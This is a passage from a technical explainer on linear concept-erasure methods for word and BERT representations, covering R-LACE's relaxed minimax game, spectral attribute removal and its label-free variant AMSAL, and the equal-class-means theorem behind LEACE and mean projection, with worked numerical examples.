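with eigenvalues $\tfrac12\pm\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. They lie between 0 and 1 exactly when the point (a, b) is in a disc of radius ½. The true projections form the circle at its edge, and the average from the example above is the centre. In higher dimensions the Fantope is no longer a disc, but the projections of rank k are still its extreme points, the ones that are not averages of other members.

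The paper is inconsistent about whether M holds the directions to keep or the directions to remove. Its original game multiplies each vector by a projection of rank d − k, which holds the directions to keep. Its relaxed game gives the matrix a trace of k, the number of directions to remove, but still multiplies the vectors by it. Taken literally, with 300 coordinates and k = 1, the relaxed game would keep about one direction and delete the other 299. It would then be trivial, because keeping any single direction at right angles to the difference between the class means would defeat the predictor. *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, by Ravfogel and colleagues, has the same mismatch.

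The eigenvalues reported for a trained matrix settle the question. In a run with k = 6, six of them were close to 1 and the rest close to 0, so M holds the removed directions. The predictor therefore has to see (I − M)x, and the relaxed game is

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal{F}_k}\ \min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(z_i,\ \theta^\top (I-M)x_i\big).$$

Each eigenvalue of M is the fraction of a representation's component along the corresponding eigenvector that the edit removes. An eigenvalue of 1 deletes the component, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 0.85 shrinks it to 15%. One could equally well train I − M, the matrix of kept directions, because it lies in the Fantope of trace d − k whenever M lies in the Fantope of trace k.

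### One round of training

Each iteration draws a batch of inputs and makes four changes:

1. Hold M fixed and move θ a small step down the gradient of the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and move M a small step up the gradient of the loss.
3. Replace M by the average of itself and its transpose, which makes it symmetric.
4. Replace M by the nearest member of the Fantope.

For log loss the gradients are simple. Let $e_i=z_i-\sigma(\theta^\top(I-M)x_i)$ be the predictor's error on input i, and let $g=\sum_i e_i x_i$ be the sum of the inputs weighted by those errors. With learning rate η, the first two steps are

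$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(I-M)\,g,\qquad M\leftarrow M+\eta\,\theta g^\top.$$

The predictor moves towards g as far as the current edit allows, and M grows along θ and g. If θ starts at zero and the two classes are the same size, every error is ½ or −½, and g is parallel to the difference between the class means. The first updates therefore push M towards the direction that needs deleting. The weights of a fully trained logistic regression generally point in a different direction, which is one reason INLP needs so many rounds. This difference may help explain why R-LACE needs to remove only one direction, though Ravfogel and colleagues do not discuss it.

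The third step is included because the matrix $\theta g^\top$ is usually not symmetric. The paper's formulas leave this step implicit. It does not change the projection onto the Fantope, because the average of a matrix and its transpose is the nearest symmetric matrix, and every member of the Fantope is symmetric.

For the fourth step, Ravfogel and colleagues use a lemma that Vu and others published in 2013 for a different problem, sparse principal component analysis. Decompose M into eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Keep the eigenvectors, subtract one common shift γ from all the eigenvalues, and clip the results to the range from 0 to 1:

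$$\lambda_j^{+}=\min\big(\max(\lambda_j-\gamma,\,0),\,1\big),\qquad \text{with } \gamma \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j\lambda_j^{+}=k.$$

Suppose that k = 1 and the gradient step has left M with eigenvalues 1.4, 0.7 and 0.2. With no shift, clipping gives 1, 0.7 and 0.2, which add up to 1.9, so the shift must be positive. A shift of 1 is too large, because it leaves only 0.4. The total never rises as γ grows, so a computer can find the right value by bisection, halving the interval between a shift that is too small and one that is too large. The answer here is 0.55:

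| Eigenvalue after the gradient step | Minus 0.55 | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | −0.35 | 0 |

The new eigenvalues add up to 1, as required, but the matrix is not a projection, since it removes 85% of one direction and 15% of another. The step produces a projection whenever the k-th eigenvalue exceeds the next by at least 1. For example, if the largest eigenvalue were 1.9 instead of 1.4, a shift of 0.8 would give 1, 0 and 0.

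The conference slides by Ravfogel and colleagues summarise the procedure as training an arbitrary matrix and pulling it back to the convex hull at every step. When training stops, R-LACE decomposes M once more, completely deletes the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and leaves every other direction untouched. This rounding gives the nearest true projection. For the matrix in the table, it would delete the first direction and restore the second to full size.

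### The settings in the experiments

The experiments on 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors used the male-leaning and female-leaning words but not the neutral ones, with 7,350 words for training, 3,150 for development and 4,500 for testing. Ravfogel and colleagues ran plain stochastic gradient descent for 50,000 iterations, or about 870 passes through the training words, with batches of 128 words and a learning rate of 0.005, which they chose on the development set. The predictor and the matrix each took one step per iteration.

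Every 1,000 batches, they froze the matrix, trained the predictor to convergence and recorded its loss. At the end they returned the matrix with the highest recorded loss, which was not necessarily the last one, and tested it with new scikit-learn logistic regressions. They tried every k from 1 to 20, with five random starts. Each k requires its own R-LACE run because k fixes the trace of M, whereas a single INLP run produces a projection for every k along the way.

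For the biographies, they first reduced the BERT vectors to 300 dimensions by principal component analysis. They used batches of 256, the same learning rate and a weight decay of 0.0001, which pulls the trained parameters slightly towards zero at each step. To save time, they ran R-LACE on only the first 100,000 of the 255,710 training biographies, but tested it on all the test data. Here k went up to 100.

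### The relaxed game is not convex-concave

In a convex-concave game, the loss is convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's. Under mild conditions, the order of moves doesn't change the value of such a game, and some algorithms provably converge to a solution. An earlier version of the R-LACE paper claimed that the relaxed game is convex-concave.

The claim that the loss is concave in M is wrong. For a fixed θ, the score $\theta^\top(I-M)x$ changes linearly with M, and log loss is a convex function of the score, so the total loss is convex in M as well as in θ. For example, if positive scores mean male, and one matrix gives a male-labelled input a score of 2 while another gives it −2, the losses are 0.13 and 2.13, which average 1.13. The matrix halfway between the two gives a score of 0 and a loss of 0.69. If the loss were concave in M, the loss at the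 halfway matrix would be at least 1.13.

Expanding the set of projections to the Fantope makes the set convex but doesn't change the curvature of the loss. The eraser still maximises a convex function, which can have many local maxima, and a gradient method may converge to a poor one.

Ravfogel and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrected version of the paper in November 2024, crediting David Schneider-Joseph, a co-author of *LEACE*, with finding the error. A footnote now calls the game "convex–convex", and the maximisation comes first because they can no longer argue that the order doesn't matter. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* makes the same claim about the linear game and extends it to a nonlinear version, which applies the relaxed game with k = 1 to features that approximate a kernel. The extended claim fails for the same reason, since the loss is still convex in M.

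For a binary concept, the mistake did not affect the value of the game. Removing the difference between the class means prevents the predictor from doing better than the best constant guess, whose loss is also the value of the game when the predictor moves first.

### Why the trained matrix ends up close to a projection

The convexity that invalidates the original claim also explains why the relaxation is fairly harmless. Every matrix in the Fantope is a weighted average of true projections. The matrix M in the table, for example, is 0.85 times the projection onto its first eigenvector plus 0.15 times the projection onto its second. A convex function's value at an average is no higher than the average of its values, so at least one of those projections gives the predictor as high a loss as M does, or higher. For a fixed predictor, a true projection therefore always attains the maximum over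 the Fantope.

This agrees with the eigenvalues that Ravfogel and colleagues report for k = 6, which they take as a sign that the approximation is tight. The evidence is a single spectrum from the word-vector experiment. The argument doesn't prove that training must end this way, because it applies to the best matrix against one fixed predictor, while in R-LACE each matrix step is small and the predictor keeps changing.

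Partial removal also gives no lasting protection, because a new probe can undo any invertible edit. If the edit shrinks the gender component to 15% of its size, the predictor can compensate by multiplying its weight along that direction by about 6.7. When k = 1, any matrix M in the Fantope that is not a projection has all its eigenvalues below 1, so I − M is invertible, and a fully trained predictor with unbounded weights reaches the same loss as on the original vectors. The loss can be higher only at the projections, where it changes discontinuously.

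One of the paper's appendices overlooks this. It treats the loss of the fully trained predictor as a function of the matrix alone and calls maximising it an "easy" concave problem. The function isn't concave. When two projections each make the concept harder to predict, the fully trained predictor still recovers everything at the midpoint between them, so the loss is lower there than at either projection. A concave function can't be lower at a midpoint than at both ends. The loss is also flat around that midpoint, so its gradient doesn't show which direction would increase it.

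R-LACE presumably escapes this difficulty because it trains the predictor for only one gradient step per iteration. The predictor can't immediately compensate when a direction shrinks, so the loss rises for a while, which gives a useful signal for updating M. The periodic checks, however, train the predictor to convergence. They are meaningful only if M is a true projection or has been rounded to one, since even an eigenvalue of 0.99 leaves the concept recoverable.

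### Rotation and early selection

This method of alternating gradient steps is called gradient descent-ascent, and it is not guaranteed to converge. A common failure is rotation, in which the two players keep reacting to each other without settling. Ravfogel and colleagues saw this in their runs, where the objective did "not converge smoothly".

For example, suppose that the average vectors of the two classes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and that the second coordinate hardly varies. The eraser should delete the first coordinate. If it does so when the predictor's weights are (1, 1), all scores become roughly zero and the loss is 0.69 per input. But deleting the direction 22.5 degrees above the first axis does more damage to this particular predictor. The weights then act like (−0.21, 0.50), so both classes get scores with the wrong sign and the loss rises to about 0.80. The concept is still present,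 so the predictor can tell the classes apart again once it reverses the signs of its weights, and the eraser then has to choose another direction.

The best deletion against the current predictor can therefore be a bad one against the next. The same deletion is best against both only when the current predictor's weights are parallel to the difference between the class means, since no deletion can then reverse the order of the classes' average scores.

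Ravfogel and colleagues rely on the periodic checks instead of a convergence guarantee. They report that in every case, given enough iterations, a fully trained predictor at some point did no better than majority accuracy on the development set. According to the appendix, they stop at that point and keep the projection, but according to the detailed settings, they keep the projection with the highest loss. Because this approach worked, they did not try algorithms with convergence guarantees. The guarantees they cite are for convex-concave games, so they would not have applied to R-LACE.

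The checks are more reliable than the training they monitor. Training is erratic, and nobody can say in advance which iteration will produce a good projection. But once the projection is fixed, logistic regression is a convex problem, so a solver can find the lowest possible loss and not just a local minimum. For a binary concept with balanced classes, if that lowest loss is log 2 on the training data, no linear predictor can achieve a lower log loss on those vectors than by predicting 50% for every word. The loss still has to be measured on fresh data, because with 7,350 words and 300 coordinates, a projection can partly fit accidents of the sample.

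Retraining the predictor to convergence also separates R-LACE from ordinary adversarial training, which Ravfogel and colleagues criticise as "notoriously unstable". There, an adversary can fail because its own training went wrong, and a new one may still find the concept. R-LACE uses a frozen encoder and a linear predictor, so retraining takes little enough compute to do 50 times in a run.

The Fantope step requires a full eigendecomposition of a d × d matrix, and the computation this takes grows roughly with the cube of d. Each decomposition is quick at 300 coordinates, but a run needs 50,000 of them, and the word-vector experiments, with 20 values of k and five starts each, needed about five million. Compared with 300 coordinates, each decomposition would take about 17 times as much computation for the 768 coordinates of a standard BERT model, and about 2,500 times as much for a language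 model with 4,096. Reducing the vectors to 300 dimensions first avoids this extra computation, but it also discards information unrelated to the concept.

The kernel version has the same computational burden. Ravfogel and colleagues estimate its running time as proportional to $TL^2+L^3+L^2N$, for T steps, L features and N inputs, and consider this fast enough to be useful. The $L^3$ term covers a single decomposition that builds the features. The estimate seems to omit the decomposition that the Fantope step requires at every iteration, which would add about $TL^3$ with standard software.

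## Spectral removal: cutting the directions that covary with the concept

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), Shao and colleagues' method, deletes the few directions in which the representations covary most with the concept labels and leaves the other directions unchanged. It needs a single matrix decomposition, whereas R-LACE finds its projection through tens of thousands of gradient steps, each followed by an eigendecomposition.

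### The algorithm

SAL starts from n representations $x_i$ and their labels $z_i$, with each label written as a vector of d′ entries. The usual way to write the label of a concept with several classes is one-hot coding, which has one entry per class: a 1 for the input's own class and a 0 for every other. The steps are:

1. Estimate the cross-covariance by averaging the products of representations and labels:

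$$\Omega=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i z_i^\top.$$

2. Compute the singular value decomposition $\Omega=U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of U are d unit vectors at right angles to each other in the space of representations, and the columns of V are the same for the space of labels. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, none of them negative.
3. Choose k and drop the first k columns of U. Call the matrix of remaining columns $\bar U$.
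4. Replace each x by $\bar U\bar U^\top x$.

If X and Z have mean zero, $a^\top\Omega b$ is the covariance between the weighted sums $a^\top X$ and $b^\top Z$. Among unit vectors, the first columns of U and V maximize this covariance, at $\sigma_1$. The second columns do the same among directions orthogonal to the first, and so on. Projecting the first k columns of U out of X therefore leaves $\sigma_{k+1}$ as the largest such covariance, and by the eigenvalue lemma for the projection game, no other choice of k directions makes it smaller.

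Step 4 keeps the vectors in their original d coordinates. Multiplying by $\bar U^\top$ alone would reduce them to d − k coordinates, but a linear probe could recover just as much from them.

Most uses of this decomposition keep the directions with the largest singular values and discard the rest as noise, but SAL discards the directions with the largest values and keeps the rest. *Erasure of Information from Neural Representations*, the University of Edinburgh's web page about the project, calls this "flipping singular value decomposition on its head". The "gold" in the SAL paper's title refers to the directions with small singular values that other methods discard.

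### How many directions to delete

The rank of Ω is the number of its nonzero singular values, and it can't exceed d or d′. Once k reaches the rank, the representation has no covariance with the labels along the remaining columns of U, so deleting more of them destroys other information without hiding anything further about the concept, at least from a linear probe. *LEACE* calls the version with k equal to the rank "full-rank SAL". The next section proves that this version removes all linear information about the concept.

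For smaller k, Shao and colleagues offer a threshold rule. The user sets a number α of at least 1, and SAL takes the smallest k for which

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_{k+1}}>\alpha.$$

Suppose the singular values are 6, 3 and 0.2, and α is 10. Deleting one direction gives a ratio of 6/3 = 2, which is below α. Deleting two gives 6/0.2 = 30, so k = 2. A higher α means more thorough removal. With α = 50, the rule would delete all three directions.

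The rule compares the leftover covariance only with the largest covariance, which is a weak guide to how well a probe could do. A direction can have a tiny covariance with the label because the representations barely vary along it, yet a probe that gives that direction a large weight may predict the label almost perfectly.

### What rescaling would change

Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels and ranks directions by how much the representations vary along them. Deleting the top principal components could therefore remove much information and still leave gender readable in a low-variance direction.

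Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a closer relative of SAL because it also pairs X with Z. The difference is that it ranks directions by correlation instead of covariance. It first rescales X and Z so that each has variance one in every direction, and then decomposes

$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1/2}.$$

SAL ranks directions by covariance, so its order depends on the units of X, and multiplying one coordinate by a constant can reverse it. Suppose a concept consists of two unrelated labels, each with standard deviation 1. Coordinate 1 of the representation has standard deviation 10 and a correlation of 0.2 with the first label. Coordinate 2 has standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the second. The covariances are 2 and 0.9, so SAL with k = 1 deletes coordinate 1 and leaves the second label easy to predict. CCA, which ranks by correlation, would put coordinate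 2 first.

At full rank the order no longer matters, but rescaling still affects how much else the edit removes. Suppose the label is a single number, and two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 100 and 1 but the same covariance with the label. SAL deletes the diagonal direction (1, 1), which moves the vectors by an average squared distance of (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, half of their total variance. If X is first rescaled so that each coordinate has unit variance, the second coordinate has ten times the covariance of the first, so the direction to delete lies almost along the second axis. After the rescaling is undone, this edit also reduces the covariance with the label to zero, but its average squared change is only about 2.

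LEACE applies this rescaling only to X, so its projection is oblique in the original coordinates. Rescaling Z as well, as CCA does, would change only the order of the directions, which doesn't matter because LEACE deletes all of them.

SAL's edit is easier to compute than the rescaling because it needs only the d × d′ matrix Ω, which has one or two columns for a binary concept. The rescaling needs the full d × d covariance of X and its inverse square root.

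### Why the experiments needed two directions

When Shao and colleagues removed gender from GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier was still perfectly accurate after they deleted one direction, and its accuracy fell to 50.2% after they deleted two. Deleting one should have been enough, because the cross-covariance has rank one for a binary concept.

The most likely explanation is that they did not centre the data. The formula for Ω in step 1 gives the cross-covariance only if X or Z has mean zero. The paper assumes that both do, "without loss of generality", but the formula does not subtract a mean. The coding of the labels matters too. The paper describes the labels in the word-vector experiment as z = 1 for male words and z = −1 for female ones, while *LEACE* describes the labels in all of SAL's experiments as one-hot.

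A small example shows which combination fits the results. Let the representations have three coordinates and the two classes be the same size, with a male mean of (10, 1, 0) and a female mean of (10, −1, 0). All words share the large first coordinate, and only the second coordinate differs between the genders. With one-hot labels and no centring, each column of Ω is half of a class mean:

$$\Omega=\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\0.5&-0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

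This matrix has rank two. Its first left singular vector is (1, 0, 0), the direction of the overall mean, and gender comes second. The other ways of preparing the data all put gender first:

| Labels | Centred? | Singular values | First direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | No | 7.07, 0.71 | Overall mean |
| One-hot | Yes | 0.71, 0 | Gender |
| 1 and −1 | No | 1 | Gender |
| 1 and −1 | Yes | 1 | Gender |

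With labels of 1 and −1, the shared coordinate cancels because the classes are the same size. Only uncentred data with one-hot labels reproduce the published pattern. Deleting the first direction moves the class means to (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), which a probe separates as easily as before. Then deleting the second direction moves both means to the origin.

*Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations*, a follow-up paper by Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2023), gives indirect support for this reading. They deleted as many directions as the rank of Ω, which ranged from 2 to 6. Centring would have limited the rank to 1 for a binary concept and to 5 for the paper's most complicated concept, which has six classes (two genders combined with three age groups). Without centring, the limits are 2 and 6.

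The second deletion does little harm in itself, since it removes only one more dimension out of hundreds. The lack of centring has two other consequences. First, the threshold rule can stop too early. In the example, the ratio of the two singular values is 10, so with α = 5 the rule would choose k = 1, delete the overall mean and leave gender untouched. Second, SAL's published results for k = 1 may be weak evidence about the effect of deleting the concept's own direction. Their value as evidence depends on the angle between the overall mean and the difference between the classes. When the two are not at right angles, each singular vector is a mixture of both, so the first deletion removes part of the concept.

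Centring X before the decomposition would avoid both problems. Adding the mean back after the projection, as LEACE does, also keeps the edited vectors' original centre. SAL has no such term, so deleting the direction of the mean shifts the whole data set. This could reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original vectors, even one that did not use gender.

### Run time

Shao and colleagues timed SAL and INLP on the same 2.2 GHz processor:

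| Task | SAL | INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in word vectors | 0.03 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Dialect in tweets | 0.37 seconds | 100 minutes |
| Gender in biographies, FastText vectors | 0.16 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Gender in biographies, BERT vectors | 0.35 seconds | 35 minutes |

SAL learned a projection between about 1,700 and 16,000 times as fast as INLP. The comparison leaves out the time to apply the projection, because that takes one matrix multiplication under either method. The speed difference is unsurprising, since SAL passes over the data once and decomposes a matrix with a couple of columns, while INLP trains a new classifier in every round.

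The kernel version, kSAL, performs an equivalent decomposition on nonlinear features of X, using n × n matrices of similarities between inputs. It took about five hours on 15,000 training examples.

### Editing partway for a classifier that cannot change

The owner of a classifier trained on the original vectors can't always retrain it for the edited ones. For such cases Shao and colleagues tried a weaker edit, which mixes the projection with the identity matrix:

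$$x' = \big(\lambda\,\bar U\bar U^\top+(1-\lambda)I\big)\,x,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

This multiplies the component of x along each deleted direction by 1 − λ and leaves the rest of x unchanged. Setting λ = 0 changes nothing, and λ = 1 gives ordinary SAL. If gender contributes 2 points to a fixed classifier's score for a biography, it contributes 1 point at λ = 0.5.

On the biographies, gender and profession classifiers trained on the unedited vectors both lost accuracy as λ rose in steps of 0.1. Gender accuracy fell similarly under SAL and INLP, but for λ above 0.4, profession accuracy fell much more sharply under INLP. One would expect this because INLP shrinks many more directions.

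For any λ below 1 the mixture is invertible, so it offers no protection against a new probe. The drop in gender accuracy in this experiment therefore measures how much the edit disrupts an existing classifier, not whether gender is still readable. Shao and colleagues recommend the mixture only for services that cannot retrain their models, especially those whose operators have no malicious intent.

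### AMSAL: erasing a concept without paired labels

SAL needs a concept label for each input it learns from. Organisations often lack these labels because race and gender are sensitive, but they may know what share of their users belongs to each group. The 2023 paper by Shao and colleagues introduces AMSAL (Assignment-Maximization Spectral Attribute removaL) for this situation. It infers which label belongs to which input and then applies SAL.

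Let π(i) be the label that AMSAL currently assigns to input i. The objective is

$$\max_{U,V,\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^\top U V^\top z_{\pi(i)},$$

where U and V each have k columns of length one at right angles to each other. AMSAL begins with random assignments and alternates between two steps:

1. In the M-step it holds the assignments fixed, computes Ω from them and takes its singular value decomposition, which gives new matrices U and V.
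2. In the A-step it holds U and V fixed, which place inputs and labels in the same k-dimensional space, and assigns each input a label so that the matched pairs have the largest total inner product.

The A-step also limits how many inputs each label can receive. Shao and colleagues set the limits 20% to 30% above and below each group's known share and solved the step as an integer linear program, which optimises over yes-or-no choices. They ran up to 100 iterations from each of three random starts and kept the solution with the highest objective value. In a partly supervised variant, they instead kept the solution that best matched the true labels of some inputs, usually 20% of the training examples.

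For a binary concept with labels of 1 and −1 and two groups of equal size, the best U and V make the objective equal to n/2 times the distance between the group means. AMSAL therefore searches for the division of the data into two halves whose means are furthest apart. It will find gender if gender is the strongest such division in the vectors, but the objective does not favour gender over any other property that splits the data into groups of the same sizes.

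The theoretical support for the method does not rule out this problem. Shao and colleagues argue that if some hidden variable links X and Z, the correct pairing will very probably give Ω a larger sum of singular values than a random shuffle would. But this compares the correct pairing only with random ones, and a pairing that reflects a different real property of the data could give a larger sum than either. The printed proof also assumes that X and Z each average zero for every value of the hidden variable. Taken literally, this forces their cross-covariance to be zero, leaving no signal to find. Presumably only the overall means need to be zero.

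On the GloVe gender benchmark, AMSAL recovered every label correctly, and so did k-means, an ordinary clustering method. The male-leaning and female-leaning words form two clearly separate clusters, so Shao and colleagues call the benchmark "trivial to debias". The other data sets were harder. The table gives main-task accuracy followed by the TPR gap:

| Data | Correctly inferred labels | Before editing | AMSAL | SAL with true labels |
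|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, BERT | 85% | 0.79, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.18 | 0.79, 0.18 |
| Biographies, FastText | about 55% | 0.77, 0.20 | 0.74, 0.17 | 0.76, 0.12 |
| Tweets, balanced | 55–59% | 0.77, 0.14 | 0.52, 0.17 | 0.76, 0.11 |

On the BERT biographies, AMSAL did as well as SAL with the true labels, but neither reduced the gap much. The earlier SAL paper had reported a much larger reduction on similar data, from 0.21 to 0.09 with two directions removed, and the follow-up does not explain the difference. On the FastText biographies, AMSAL lost most of SAL's benefit because its inferred labels were barely better than chance. A much simpler method, inferring gender by counting words from lists associated with men and women, worked better there. Its labels matched the recorded gender over 96% of the time and gave the same results as the true labels. This method is less practical for age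 or race, because comparable word lists are hard to compile.

AMSAL fails most clearly on the tweets. Sentiment and dialect each divide this data set in half, and the labels from AMSAL, k-means and the partly supervised variant matched sentiment in 74% to 76% of cases but dialect in only 55% to 59%. SAL then erased the information needed for the main task, sentiment classification, and accuracy fell to near chance. With a fifth of the true labels known, accuracy was still only 0.57. INLP with the AMSAL labels returned the identity matrix, so it left the representations unchanged.

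Shao and colleagues report that the problem eases considerably when the two properties are split in different proportions. They tested this on tweets with an 80/20 split in sentiment and an even split in dialect, but their results support the claim only modestly. AMSAL reduced the F1 score, averaged equally over both sentiment classes, from 0.66 to 0.49, compared with 0.444 for always guessing the larger class. INLP with the same inferred labels kept the score at 0.66 but did not reduce the TPR gap.

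They expected AMSAL to be most useful for removing several concepts at once, and tested this by predicting sentiment, on a scale from one to five, for about 3,000 tweets by 817 people whose age and gender were known. AMSAL raised the average error slightly, from 0.745 to 0.754. The measure of how much errors differ across groups fell from 0.031 to 0.026 for age and from 0.011 to 0.002 for gender. The direction of these changes is encouraging, but they are small for so few people.

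Results on language models were erratic. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two nearly identical sentences, with 50% as the ideal. AMSAL improved BERT's gender score from 57.25% to 54.20%, but it worsened GPT-2's from 56.87% to 58.02% and RoBERTa's religion score from 60.95% to 73.33%. Errors in AMSAL's inferred labels can't be the whole cause, since SAL with the true labels also worsened the religion scores, from 60.95% to 71.43% for RoBERTa and from 61.90% to 77.14% for GPT-2.

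More iterations do not reliably help either. Accuracy improved most in the first few rounds, but on the tweets it rose and then fell while the objective stayed about five times as high as at the start. A user without true labels can't see accuracy fall. Shao and colleagues therefore advise comparing the inferred labels with the main-task labels, which the user has, before erasing anything. On the balanced tweets, the inferred labels matched sentiment 74% to 76% of the time, which would have been a warning.

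## Equal class means: what any linear method must achieve

For a binary concept, the squared-loss game and SAL both delete the difference between the two class means. *LEACE* explains why they agree by proving that linear predictors can do no better than a constant prediction, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same mean vector. Linear methods that fully erase a concept can therefore differ only in how they find the directions to delete and in what they do to the rest of the representation.

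### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the concept has c classes with positive frequencies $p_1,\dots,p_c$. The mean representation of class j is $\mu_j$, and the overall mean is $\mu$. The label Z is one-hot, and a linear predictor computes one score per class, $a+\Theta x$. Log loss, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex in the scores.

Formally, X linearly guards Z if, for every non-negative convex loss, no other random vector would leave the best linear predictor with a higher expected loss. *LEACE* proves that each of these conditions is equivalent to linear guardedness:

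1. For every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant prediction.
2. Every class mean $\mu_j$ equals $\mu$.
3. The cross-covariance $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is zero.
4. Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class.

Condition 1 nearly restates the definition. As in the projection game, the predictor's lowest loss is at most that of the best constant. Vectors that are always zero attain this bound, so the worst possible vectors are those that attain it. Conditions 2 and 3 are equivalent because column j of the cross-covariance is $p_j(\mu_j-\mu)$. Conditions 2 and 4 are equivalent because the average output in class j is $a+\Theta\mu_j$, which is the same in every class for every Θ exactly when the class means are equal.

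To get from equal means to condition 1, take any linear predictor and consider the inputs in class j. By convexity, their average loss is at least the loss at their average score:

$$E\big[\ell(a+\Theta X,\,j)\mid Z=j\big]\ \ge\ \ell(a+\Theta\mu_j,\,j)=\ell(a+\Theta\mu,\,j).$$

The last expression is the loss of a predictor that gives every input the scores $a+\Theta\mu$. So for every linear predictor there is a constant one that does at least as well.

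The converse needs only log loss. The best constant predictor assigns each class its frequency $p_j$. At that point, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights for class j is

$$E\big[(p_j-Z_j)X\big]=-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z_j).$$

If any column of the cross-covariance is nonzero, moving the weights slightly along that column lowers the loss, so the constant predictor is not the best linear predictor.

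Hinge loss would not work in this half of the proof. Suppose 90% of inputs belong to one class, and each input is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes and with means of 0 and 0.1. The hinge loss is lowest when the support vector machine ignores this number and assigns every input to the larger class, even though the class means differ. A support vector machine that does no better than majority accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of erasure than a logistic regression that cannot improve on the log loss of always predicting the label frequencies.

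A concept can also be a number, such as a person's age. Zero covariance then guarantees only that linear regression with squared error predicts the concept no better than a constant does.

### What every successful edit deletes

Suppose an edit replaces x by $Px+b$. The new cross-covariance is $P\Sigma_{XZ}$, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0.$$

The shift b does not affect whether the class means are equal. P must map the difference between each class mean and the overall mean to zero, but it can act on the other directions in any way.

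The columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ add up to zero because the offsets cancel when weighted by class frequency. They therefore span at most c − 1 dimensions, or one for a binary concept and 17 for 18 parts of speech. Fewer deletions are enough when the offsets span fewer dimensions. If the mean of the neutral GloVe words lay on the line between the male and female means, a single deletion would make all three means equal.

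The theorem also qualifies Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that gender is spread over many directions. Many directions can predict gender at once, but each separates the class averages only if it is not at right angles to the difference between them. Deleting that difference therefore removes the separation along every direction.

A perfect R-LACE solution, whose projection raises the fully trained predictor's log loss to that of the best constant, must also make the class means equal. For a binary concept with k = 1, the only orthogonal projection that does this removes the direction of the difference between the means. If R-LACE scores differently from SAL or mean projection in that setting, the difference must be due to incomplete training or different samples of data.

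*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* introduced mean projection for binary concepts. The method computes the mean of each class and deletes the direction $\mu_1-\mu_0$. The paper motivates this informally, on the grounds that the projected classes should be as similar as possible and the mean is one of a distribution's most characteristic values. It gives no guarantee for the method, but the later theorem does.

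For c classes, mean projection deletes c − 1 directions. With female, male and neutral words, these are the differences between the neutral mean and each of the other two means. An implementation should recompute the second difference after deleting the first. If it deletes the original second difference instead, the male mean generally stays apart from the other two, unless the two original differences are at right angles.

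SAL makes the class means equal when k, the number of directions it deletes, equals the rank of the cross-covariance, because the left singular vectors with nonzero singular values span the same space as its columns. Without centring, full-rank deletion still equalises the means if the labels are one-hot, but it usually removes an extra direction. Uncentred labels of 1 and −1 can fail when the classes differ in size, because Ω then has the single column $p\mu_1-(1-p)\mu_0$, where p is the proportion of inputs in class 1. If 80% of inputs are in class 1, deleting this column generally leaves the mean of class 0 four times as far from the origin as that of class 1, in the same direction.

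Fair PCA, a dimensionality reduction method, leads to the same condition. Ordinary PCA keeps the k directions along which the data vary most. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues, 2023) seeks a version whose output no function can use to predict a person's demographic group. Such a projection may not exist, so the paper requires only zero covariance between the group and every linear function of the output, which it shows is equivalent to equal group means. The algorithm projects the data onto the subspace orthogonal to the difference between the group means, then runs PCA within it.

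Fair PCA satisfies the condition at every permitted k, up to d − 1 for two groups and d − m + 1 for m groups. At k = d − 1 with two groups, it keeps the same subspace as mean projection. A smaller k also discards directions unrelated to the group, which makes sense only if the user wants shorter vectors.

Kleindessner and colleagues also handle several attributes at once by stacking their label columns. Erasing gender with two groups and race with three then removes at most three dimensions. This equalises the means by gender and by race separately, but the means of combinations, such as Black women and white women, can still differ. Treating the six combinations as the classes of a single concept prevents this but removes up to five dimensions.

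### An example in the plane

Take two classes of equal size with means (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each class the points are normally distributed, with variance 1 in the first coordinate, variance 4 in the second and no correlation.

The best linear probe divides each coordinate of the difference between the class means by that coordinate's within-class variance, which gives weights proportional to (4, 1). The score $4x_1+x_2$ averages 5 in one class and −5 in the other, with a variance of 20 within each class. The threshold at zero is therefore $5/\sqrt{20}\approx1.12$ standard deviations from each class average, and the probe is right 86.8% of the time.

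Across both classes together, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma_{XX}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&5\end{pmatrix},$$

and a least-squares probe also has weights proportional to (4, 1). INLP's first round deletes that direction and leaves only the direction (1, −4). The score $x_1-4x_2$ averages −3 in one class and 3 in the other, with a variance of 65. The best accuracy is still 64.5%, so INLP needs another round, which deletes the one remaining direction and with it all the data.

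Mean projection deletes the direction (1, 1) instead, leaving only $x_1-x_2$ for each point. This averages zero in both classes, and the best linear accuracy is 50%. No other kind of classifier does better in this example. Kleindessner and colleagues prove that if the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, equal means make their distributions identical. Real representations rarely meet these conditions, so nonlinear probes can often still predict the class.

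The mean squared change from mean projection equals the variance along the deleted direction, which here is (2 + 1 + 1 + 5)/2 = 4.5 out of a total variance of 7.

### LEACE: the nearest edit that qualifies

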